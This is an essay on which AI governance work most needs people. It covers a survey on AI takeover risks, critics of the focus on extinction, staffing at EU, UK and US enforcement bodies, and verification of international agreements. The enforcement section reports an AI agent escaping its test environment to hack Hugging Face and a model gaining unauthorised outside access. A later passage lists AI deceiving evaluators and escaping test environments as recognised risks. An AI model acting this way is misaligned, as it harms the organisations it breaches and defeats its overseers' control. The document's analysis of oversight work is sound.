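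The organisers asked respondents whether each risk should get more or fewer resources "on the current margin", on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled takeover by people averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. Respondents could also pick up to three of 14 sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy. Technical safety research ranked tenth, chosen by 15% of respondents.

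Critics soon questioned how much these answers show. One argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a cluster of ideas that represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Prominent people in that cluster had also written memos for the event arguing that takeover by people deserves more attention, and the organisers had put some of these on the reading list. Another critic named five schools of thought that a broader meeting would include, such as academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI. An attendee replied that about half of them had been decently represented.

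An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group, which is natural at an event about existential risk. The organiser replied that the memo recommendations had applied only at the start, and that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent. Memos about the dangers of AI that obeys its operators got many votes, while some recommended memos got few. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos, but didn't have full data on this.

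The reply makes it less likely that the memos produced the result on takeover. If ten of the 43 had been neutral without the memos, a majority of 33 would still have wanted more work on it. But the same people voted on the memos and answered the poll, so the votes can't independently confirm the result. The fourth paper in the series *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* gives four conditions for useful collective opinion. Participants should bring their own information, answer without influence from each other, and draw on varied local knowledge, and there must be a way to combine their answers. The Summit poll clearly meets only the last condition.

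Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently. Some may have imagined a fixed budget, in which more money for one risk means less for another, and others a budget that could grow for every risk. A person who values work on misalignment highly could mark it down under a fixed budget and up under a growing one. The average of −0.14 is also very close to zero. If individual answers varied by about a point, the standard error with 59 people would be 0.13, so the poll is poor evidence that the field should do less on misalignment. The answers from the group with earlier AGI dates are more relevant to anyone who has brought their own date forward since February.

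A poll of people from outside this circle gives a partial check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most respondents expected systems like AGI within a few years. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of US leadership in AI. The sponsor is less independent than the sample, since *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) discloses that the project was supported by the Future of Life Institute, a partner in it, which published a well-known call for a pause in AI development in 2023. The answers support the Summit guests' alarm, but they don't support ranking takeover by people above misalignment.

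### Different views of the risk

Many people who work on AI policy think existential risk is the wrong priority. Two days after the letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that talk of imagined "powerful digital minds" distracted from existing harms, such as the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power. According to *Future Shock*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations but focused on companies' accountability for what their products generate and on transparency about training data.

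Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, develop this position for AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group. They take long-term risks seriously but make three objections to the usual case for prioritising extinction:

- It treats the arrival of AGI as a given, when society could choose whether to build it.
- It multiplies speculative probabilities by the enormous number of people who might live in the future, so that nothing in the present can compete.
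- It looks neutral because everyone opposes extinction, but it pushes aside rights and dignity, which are hard to put into a formula.

Their own list contains assessments of how AI systems affect fundamental rights, tests of chatbots' safeguards against election misinformation, and investigations of data centres, working conditions and discrimination.

The first objection doesn't apply to everyone who worries about extinction. Barnett and Scher, for example, want governments to be able to stop the development of superintelligence. The second objection is right that these probabilities are personal judgements, but the case for concern doesn't depend on counting future generations. Even the 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 that generalist forecasters gave in 2022 means about 30 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Loi and colleagues' point about long causal chains is stronger.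 Violations of rights could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy might be unable to cooperate against a later catastrophe. Methods based on scores or scenarios can easily miss this route because it is hard to model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, which limits how fast AI can transform society. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected one. The earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* warns that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to behave like previous technologies.

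Kapoor and colleagues made their claim about neglect while launching STABL, a nonprofit that will work on resilience among other things. This gives them an interest in the claim, though they may have founded it because they believed the claim. They get some support from people with other views in the Singapore document, which has a new section on resilience. Barnett and Scher would object that some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to use than to defend against. How highly to rank resilience therefore depends largely on whether defences can keep up.

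The table shows which work comes first for someone with each main worry, and what would be a good reason to move it down:

| Main worry | Work that comes first | Reason to move it down | Who supports this work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that people can't control | Monitoring chips and preparing for a halt | A halt proves unenforceable, or controlling AI proves easy | Barnett and Scher |
| A small group seizing power with AI | Preventing takeover by people | Existing checks on power prove hard to evade | 43 of 59 Summit respondents wanted more of it, though not necessarily ahead of everything else |
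| Institutions that adapt too slowly | Resilience and institutional reform | Attacks outpace any feasible defence | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Harm and unaccountable power now | Rights assessments and investigations | Extinction looks likely and preventable | Loi and colleagues |

### Combining the methods

Agreement between methods is the strongest evidence when the methods are likely to go wrong in different ways. Independent auditing of AI companies is a good test case because it comes up in several of the sources.

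1. **Write down rough odds for several futures, then look for work that helps in more than one.** Auditing would matter if companies stay private and lightly regulated, where Barnett and Scher ask how much governments should be able to see of private AI development. It would also help governments to check whether companies were obeying a halt.

2. **Ignore silence from anyone who wasn't looking.** Auditing is missing from the ranking by O'Brien and colleagues because too few people rated it. That counts neither for it nor against it.

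3. **Find out which sources share people, funders or material.** The Future of Life Institute had members on the steering committee and the writing team in Singapore, and was also a partner in the poll of national security professionals. If both supported auditing, they would count as somewhat less than two independent sources.

4. **Give extra weight to people who agree against their interests or their usual views.** The Singapore document calls for secure facilities that would let third parties examine AI systems, and its contributors include employees of the companies that would face that scrutiny. AlgorithmWatch rejects the focus on extinction but also wants companies to answer to outsiders. The tasks are not identical, however. A person who can assess discrimination in hiring software may be unable to judge whether a model could help to build a weapon.

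5. **Trace each disagreement to a belief that evidence could change.** The Summit guests' split over misalignment followed their expected dates for AGI, so new evidence about the pace of progress should change the ranking. A disagreement about whether rights can be traded against expected deaths won't go away with more data, and each person has to settle it for themselves.

6. **Compare opinions with what people do.** Hiring surveys show which posts employers struggle to fill, and submissions to the United Nations show which subjects organisations raise when they have the chance. For auditing, the useful facts are how many people can already do it, who would pay for more of them, and whether companies would let them in.

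## Government capacity to carry out and enforce AI rules

Whether companies let outside auditors in depends partly on what governments can require of them. European Union officials have been able to demand documents and model access from AI developers since August 2026, but only a few dozen people work on enforcement. The UK has a larger team of testers but can't compel companies to cooperate. The US centre that does similar work has about an eighth of the UK team's budget and no permanent director. Because of these differences, what one more employee would add varies considerably between the three.

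### From a rule to a change in company behaviour

After a legislature passes a rule, officials have several more things to do before a company behaves differently, and each needs different people.

| Step | What staff do | Main skill | If nobody does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Establish what officials may demand, and defend that in court | Administrative and competition law | Companies can refuse |
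| Technical standards | Turn a duty such as "manage serious risks" into something testable | Engineering and measurement | Each company applies its own definition |
| Evaluation | Test models and check the companies' own results | Machine learning, security, biology | Officials have to trust the companies' tests |
| Incident reporting | Receive reports, sort them and chase missing details | Case management, cybersecurity | Warnings go unread |
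| Investigation | Demand documents, interview staff and compare the evidence with the law | Investigators and lawyers with technical help | Suspicions never become findings |
| Penalty | Set a fine or corrective measure and defend it on appeal | Litigation, economics | Breaking the rule costs nothing |

The European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, used most of these steps after two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, the office judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient. That judgement required someone who knew enough about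 AI testing to see what was missing. The office then sent formal requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring.

There was also a legal difficulty, because some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market, and these models were still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market. A company could challenge that reading in court, so even good technical evidence may not lead to enforcement without good litigators.

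Adding staff at one step achieves little if another step is limiting the work. Suppose an office receives 40 incident reports a month and has two investigators, each able to investigate two. Another person to sort the reports might improve the choice of cases, but only another investigator would raise the number investigated from four to six.

### The EU AI Office has the powers and is short of people

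*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers the office has held over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order changes, up to withdrawing a model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

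*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official. Its AI safety team had 38 people and its regulation and compliance team had 34. Most of the others work on areas such as AI adoption, robotics and health. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants active enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, presumably because the two teams spend much of their time on guidance and other duties. In December 2024, Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, put the whole office at about 85 people, with around 30 implementing the Act (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). If Voss and Touzet were counting the same kind of work, the number of people doing it has barely grown, while the office has grown by 70%. But they may have been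 counting different work, since 72 people now work in the two relevant teams.

Meanwhile, amendments known as the AI omnibus have also put the office in charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The first formal requests went out in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. If checking each reply took two people three weeks (an invented figure), 30 replies would occupy all 35 enforcement staff for about five weeks. None of that time would go to the most capable models, where Touzet thinks the office should concentrate.

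The EU AI Office is getting new staff more slowly than the headlines suggested. In July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU was adding 38 people to the office. But those posts depend on the 2027 budget, and the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract jobs spread over that year, which the Commission may postpone or cancel. The jobs are for technologists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals. There are ten kinds of technologist, from chip specialists to people who test models for dangerous abilities, so the office may get only one or two of each.

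If 38 people joined the two main teams, the teams would grow from 72 to 110. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, so there would still be room for many more people. Under the logarithmic rule, the value of one more person would fall by only about a third as the teams grew to 110.

### The UK has testers but no power to compel

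The AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million a year, and it has more than 100 technical staff. A June 2026 advertisement, *Director AISI*, puts its total staff at about 200, including policy, operations and national security staff. This is far above the 75 in McAleese's list, which may also have missed people in 2025. In October the government announced another £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

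The institute's staff are good at testing models before and after release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting, describes a team that broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

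All of this depends on the companies' consent. The institute has no regulatory power, and its researchers don't receive information about how companies train the leading models, according to the same report. On its website, however, the institute mentions "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies share some methods and withhold others, but either way the companies decide what to share. Another tester in London can find a flaw and help fix it but can't make a company delay a release.

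### The US has a small centre and a large new task

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Estimates of its budget differ. Congress allocated $10 million, according to US House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, gives a baseline of $11 million and plans for $28 million in the 2027 financial year, according to its *Budget updates and discussion* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and considers it too small. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Even the planned increase would leave the centre's budget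 well below the British institute's.

The centre has problems besides money. In November, the Associated Press reported in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and that the next had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this arrangement threatens the centre's independence, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money.

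On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave government testers more to do. It called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, October 2026). *CAISI Letter* (2026), by Senator Ted Budd, lists the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency among the officials the order directs. Budd wrote the letter to ask about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results.

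Staff would have to receive a valuable secret model, keep it secure, test it for several dangers and brief senior officials within a month. If five companies each submitted four models a year and testing took the full 30 days, one or two models would be under test at any time. This would require permanent staff with security clearances, and borrowing a few experts for each launch wouldn't be enough. The six-day Mythos report suggests that a month is workable for a team with 100 technical staff. A much smaller team would have to leave some dangers untested.

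| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | 145 staff, 72 in the two main enforcement teams | About 200 staff, £66 million a year | $10 million to $15 million a year |
| Access to models | Can demand it by law | Companies agree to it | Companies agree to it |
| Planned growth | About 40 posts in 2027, if the budget allows | Another £120 million | $28 million planned for 2027 |
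| What one more person could do | Take on cases that can end in a fine | Find flaws and advise ministers | Test models, probably without publishing the results |

### Is carrying out a rule harder than thinking of one?

80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* claims that implementation is "often a bigger bottleneck" than coming up with good ideas. Its example is two US opioid laws, from 2016 and 2018. Deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the laws mainly addressed prescription drugs while illegal fentanyl was driving the increase. This is a better argument for revising laws as a threat changes than for hiring more people to carry them out, because officials could have enforced the prescription rules perfectly and still missed most of the fentanyl.

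The EU is stronger evidence. It has a law, a code of practice that most leading developers have signed, and the power to impose fines. A new paper on what the law should have said would do little to help the people now working through the replies from those 30 companies. 80,000 Hours is probably right about that stage.

In Washington the claim is harder to assess, because Congress hasn't passed a general law on frontier AI for anyone to enforce. 80,000 Hours counts drafting workable language and negotiating between agencies as implementation, and people who can do this may well be scarce. But that definition is so broad that it includes much of what policy researchers already do. A narrower claim is more useful to someone choosing a job: once a binding rule exists, an extra person will usually add more by carrying it out than by proposing another.

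Enforcement also produces research questions. An official deciding whether a company's tests were adequate needs a defensible standard, and a researcher could help write it. The questions most likely to matter to a regulator this year come from open cases, so a researcher who talks to case officers has an advantage over one who works from a general list of research questions.

### State governments

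80,000 Hours also says that state roles are less competitive, the field is less saturated, and states move much faster than the federal government. It gives no figures for applicants or staff, so the claim about saturation is an informed impression. The claim about speed has better support, since California's SB 53 already requires transparency reports and Illinois passed its audit bill, SB 315, while Congress was still discussing a draft. Illinois isn't among the five states that 80,000 Hours recommends (California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington), which suggests that a bill's progress is a better guide to where to work than the size of the state.

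A state rule can have effects far beyond the state. Anyone can read a report that California makes a company publish, and an audit for Illinois would probably examine the same models that the company sells everywhere. Staff would matter in cases like the complaint about SpaceXAI's missing report for Grok 4.5, where the attorney general's office would be taking on a company with plenty of lawyers. One person who understands both AI and state law could make a large difference there, if the office wants to act.

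The main risk to state work is federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan bill would bar new state laws about AI model development for three years, but it was only a discussion draft, and Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) noted that sustained opposition to the bar could stall or fragment the legislation. Suppose a state job would do twice as much good as a federal one if states keep their powers, and no good if they lose them. If the chance of pre-emption is one in three, the state job still does a third more good in expectation. The federal job is better only if the chance is above one half.

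That calculation undervalues some state jobs. A ban on new state laws would hurt a legislator's AI adviser more than an investigator enforcing an existing law, and either could take their experience to a federal agency. Pre-emption would also move work to the federal government, including licensing auditors, which CAISI would struggle to do well in its current state.

### Independent evaluation and METR's look inside Anthropic

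Governments can use outside evaluators when they lack technical staff, but evaluators have the same problem getting access. For example, METR used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

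Faster progress leaves officials less time to notice a new danger and respond. Outsiders with only the August report would have misunderstood the situation, so inside access was valuable.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers accelerate their AI research. This reason may be sound, since faster AI research could make the problem worse. The redactions don't show that METR itself saw too little, but they prevent other experts from checking its estimate against the best evidence. METR's access also lasts only as long as companies agree to it.

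The case supports giving officials a legal right of access more than it supports full publication. Officials with a duty of confidentiality could examine the evidence without passing it to competitors, and a company couldn't withdraw access when the findings became embarrassing. The EU's powers come closest to this, but it is uncertain whether they cover a company's internal research before it releases a model, given the dispute over models in testing. Even with clear powers, the EU would need staff who know which data to request and can tell a real acceleration from one that appears only because of the benchmarks chosen.

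Christoph says independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even scarcer than the AI Office's own staff. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps, but it is advisory and can't replace full-time investigators. METR, government institutes and AI companies also compete for many of the same people. If an evaluator leaves METR for the AI Office, the public gains someone with legal powers but loses an independent tester. Someone who comes from a neighbouring field, such as security auditing or drug regulation, adds to the total number of evaluators.

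### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Below the senior leaders, staff at the UK institute can earn up to £145,000, and many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. The institute has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, which suggests that interesting work and access to unreleased models can make up for much lower pay. The AI Office offers an initial one-year contract, extendable to six years in total, which makes it harder to recruit people who would have to move to Brussels.

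Citizenship rules exclude many capable people. The AI Office's contract jobs require EU citizenship and a working knowledge of two EU languages, and its lawyers also need at least two years of relevant experience, including hands-on audits, investigations or compliance work. Most US federal jobs require US citizenship. The UK seems more flexible, at least for some posts, since an American in his twenties leads the AI Security Institute's red team.

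According to the guide *The US AI policy landscape*, federal agencies are notoriously slow to hire, and security clearance for White House jobs can take from a few months to more than a year. A department with the money for a post may still be unable to create it, because finance ministries often limit headcount separately from spending. In *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), Emran Mian, then the top official in the UK's technology department, suggested exempting early-career talent programmes from headcount limits so that government could rely less on contractors.

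Turnover and reorganisation can also weaken government capacity. US political appointees usually leave with their administration, and CAISI lost two directors even without a change of president. In July 2026 the new British government disbanded the department that housed the AI Security Institute. One member of the House of Lords warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, "an eternity in AI", Computer Weekly reported.

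These obstacles reduce both the number of people who apply for a post and the number who get one, so people who meet the requirements tend to be harder to replace. An EU citizen who has run competition investigations and understands how developers test models would be difficult to replace at the AI Office. A talented American machine learning researcher without a clearance may be easier to replace in a classified testing team, because someone who already has a clearance can start a year earlier.

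### When more staff wouldn't help

Some people think weak powers or a lack of political will limit enforcement before staff shortages do. The best evidence comes from the United States, where the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. The government did this with a tiny testing centre because it had a legal tool and wanted to use it. Conversely, tripling the centre's staff wouldn't inform the public if the White House still wanted the results kept private.

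But officials who have the power to enforce rules and lack technical expertise can easily act against the wrong target. If they can't test a model well, they will struggle to say which danger justified withdrawing it, or what the company must fix before it can return. Expertise can also bring access that the law doesn't provide, as the British institute's early look at Mythos shows.

Politics could become the main limit on enforcement in Brussels too. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences. Senior officials may hesitate to fine an American AI developer, however strong the case. Christoph sees a more encouraging precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined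 nobody in the first year. Even so, Christoph says, platforms began to take compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission's information requests and preliminary findings. Officials need less political courage to request information than to impose a fine, but the requests take a lot of staff time.

A job candidate can find out what is holding a team back by asking what it would do with twice as many people. If the managers describe specific cases they have had to put off, the team is short of staff. If they describe finished work that ministers won't use or that the law doesn't let them act on, another employee is unlikely to make much difference until the politics or the law changes.

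## International agreements and AI-enabled takeover by people

A regulator's powers stop at the border, and they offer little protection against a government that misuses AI at home. Lists of gaps in AI governance therefore often also include international agreements and AI-enabled takeover by people. For agreements, the shortages with the best evidence are of engineers who can verify compliance and people who know China well. Takeover by people probably has even fewer specialists, but there is less evidence about what one more could achieve.

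### What work on agreements involves

Most plans put the United States and China first because they have most of the hardware. A UN scientific panel estimates that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Someone has to decide what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi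 meeting* (2026) reported that the channel still wasn't operating in mid-November and that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Diplomats negotiate the terms of an agreement. Treaty lawyers write the definitions and set the consequences of a breach, and engineers and inspectors check whether the parties comply. China specialists work out what Chinese officials mean and which institutions can deliver on a promise. A Chinese standards committee, for instance, has published a safety framework whose listed risks include models deceiving their evaluators, escaping test environments and improving themselves. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that this framework is only guidance. China's binding rules cover training data and algorithms, but they apply to companies that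 offer a service to the public. A negotiator who mistook the framework for law would overestimate what China enforces, but it is still useful evidence of how many worries China and the United States share.

This need for expertise is separate from employers' difficulty in finding Mandarin speakers, since fluency alone doesn't teach anyone which ministry matters.

Other countries have at most a tenth of that computing power, so they need other sources of influence. On a panel summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Eileen Donahoe pointed to two useful contributions from such countries, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, each of which gave rivals a shared text to argue from.

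### The summits of 2026

| Forum | Result in 2026 | Next step | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks | An incident channel, a regular dialogue, and human involvement in major military action | Leaders meet in Miami in mid-December | The channel wasn't working by mid-November |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 member states met in Geneva in July | New York, May 2027 | It has a mandate for only one more session |
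| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries signed China's founding agreement in July | Setting up, probably in Shanghai | No Western members |
| G20 | Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" in November | Summit in November 2027 | President Trump rejects international guardrails |

The G7 met in June and invited the heads of several AI companies to lunch with the leaders. Child safety was prominent in its declarations. Participants in a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, described China's new organisation as more about optics than clear commitments. They also worried that it and Pax Silica, an American-led group that protects technology supply chains, could split AI governance into two camps.

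Britain's plan deals most directly with losing control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft international standards before the Miami meeting. Turning them into a text that 20 governments might accept is a well-defined job with a deadline of November 2027, so people who can already draft standards or negotiate are more useful here than people who would need two years of training.

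The plan may still fail because the G20 works by consensus. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### CeSIA's audit of the UN submissions

Before the Geneva meeting, governments, companies and other organisations sent the UN 1,534 written submissions. CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, searched them for particular words. The head of CeSIA published the counts in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026):

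| Term | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 518 | 34% |
| Biorisk | 32 | 2% |
| Superintelligence | 15 | 1% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 15 | 1% |
| Takeover | 1 | 0.1% |

CeSIA searched the submissions for exact strings, which is a poor way to find an idea that people express in many ways. A search for "cyber" also matches "cybersecurity" and "cyberbullying", while a search for "takeover" misses submissions that describe AI resisting correction without using that word. A reader used a language model to check every submission for the idea and found that 108 (7%) raised loss of control or something similar.

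CeSIA's head accepted that the search had been too narrow but defended a different claim, that under 1% of submissions mention existential risk. Of 64 submissions that CeSIA's tool had tagged as concerning AI with its own goals, about nine (0.6% of all submissions) mentioned extinction, permanent disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. If the same share of the reader's 108 did, the number would be about 15, or 1% of all submissions, so explicit concern about existential risk was rare on either count.

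The audit measures what people chose to write, not how many people work on the subject. Some organisations leave extinction out on purpose. CeSIA's head describes a joint submission from about ten groups that named no specific risk because the drafters feared officials would dismiss it if it did. Most of the groups had called for red lines on AI. CeSIA declined to sign. A tenth submission mentioning extinction would increase the number of such submissions by 11%, but it would be one of more than 1,500 documents, and the audit doesn't show whether officials act on any of them.

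A second claim in the essay is more relevant to job seekers. To the author's knowledge, fewer than five core AI safety organisations spend even part of their time engaging with the UN, not counting the Global Dialogue. The author runs an organisation that would benefit if funders believed this, and tells readers to discount the claim accordingly. The estimate also leaves out UN officials, academics and the UN's own 40-member scientific panel, so it understates the number of people doing the work. But the author also reports being told several times that an institution was "already covered" and then finding that the coverage was a single talk in 2023, which would be hard to learn from a headcount.

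The UN therefore looks uncrowded, but this is partly because the decisions that would constrain AI developers are made elsewhere. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much without US–China cooperation on specific issues. A few more people could usefully prepare for the May 2027 session, but the case for adding several dozen is much weaker.

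### How to check that a country is keeping its word

Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether the parties can verify it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a country's declared AI work is what the country claims, and that the country isn't doing other AI work in secret. The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, so that a country would have to get past several of them to cheat.

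Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size. Checking a data centre could go like this:

1. The operator declares what its chips were doing, for example answering customers' questions.
2. Devices on the network cables record the traffic, and meters measure the electricity used.
3. A secure set of computers, which can send very little data out, repeats a random sample of the declared work and compares the results with the recorded traffic.
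4. Inspectors compare the electricity used with what the declared work should need. A large surplus suggests undeclared work.
5. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and satellite images help to find data centres that nobody declared.

Inspectors need to check only a random sample of the declared tasks. If 1% of the tasks are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false task. The hard part is letting a rival's equipment into a data centre without giving the rival a way to steal the models. In *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, verification researcher Naci Cankaya describes a design that doesn't require either country to trust the other's chips. Engineers still have to work out how to move confidential data into the secure computers and how to keep both sides from tampering with those computers.

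Few people work on this. Cankaya reports that about 40 attended a two-day workshop in Berkeley initiated by the Future of Life Institute, and calls the field "still tiny" and short of talent and money. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) describes an event in April 2026 where about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days studying data on past agreements. Many of these 100 or so people presumably have other jobs. At least two companies are building equipment. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), Amodo is testing a system that repeats declared work on a rack of Nvidia chips, and Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes.

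Cankaya and Amodo both want to attract people and money, so their views on the shortage aren't independent. Better support comes from the AI companies' own employees. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026). The signatories said these tools don't exist yet (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

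Cankaya's long list of missing skills includes designing programmable chips and data-centre networks, cryptography, security, experience verifying arms treaties, and knowledge of the Chinese AI industry. Most people with these skills have never applied for an AI governance job. A policy graduate can't easily substitute for them, so a suitable engineer is hard to replace.

An AI inspectorate would itself be hard to staff. International nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to AMC Insights (2026). The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits staff to seven years, which drives expertise away. AI inspectors would also have harder judgements to make, because the same computers can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use.

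China has even fewer people in this field. Cankaya's workshop found almost nobody in mainland China working on verification with a treaty in mind. This matters because even a good American design is of little use if Chinese engineers have had no chance to check it for hidden weaknesses. There is now at least some joint work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) bring together Chinese and Western researchers to compare methods based on oversight, mathematical proof and infrastructure. They hope to encourage research on verification that both countries can trust.

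### Preparing for an agreement that may never come

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". What has happened since fits that view: on 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). If Chan is right, someone who spends five years designing inspections may see none of them used.

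The usual reply is that verification tools take years to build, while a policy window may last only months. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an opening for a US–China agreement in the next five years, equally likely in each year, and the tools take three years to build. If engineers start now, the tools will be ready for an opening in the fourth or fifth year, which has a 4% chance of occurring. If they start a year later, the chance falls to 2%. A low chance of agreement makes the work less valuable, but it doesn't justify starting later.

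The benefit could be large enough to justify such odds. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a technical safety group, tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is now, and about 19% under a strong, enforced international agreement that slows development. Greenblatt's earlier estimate for the second case was 7%, so these estimates can change a lot. If the current figures are right, a 4% chance of securing such an agreement would reduce the risk by about one percentage point on average, and the credit for that reduction would be shared among everyone whose work made it possible.

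A more serious objection is that leaders may not want an agreement even when they could verify it. Participants at Cankaya's workshop disagreed about how far working verification technology would change leaders' minds. CeSIA's head thinks basic verification methods are already good enough to start with, and that the real obstacle is that few policymakers take the risk seriously. This view is compatible with the employees' statement if the two refer to different kinds of agreement. Countries could begin exchanging incident reports with today's tools, but they would need much better ones to enforce a halt.

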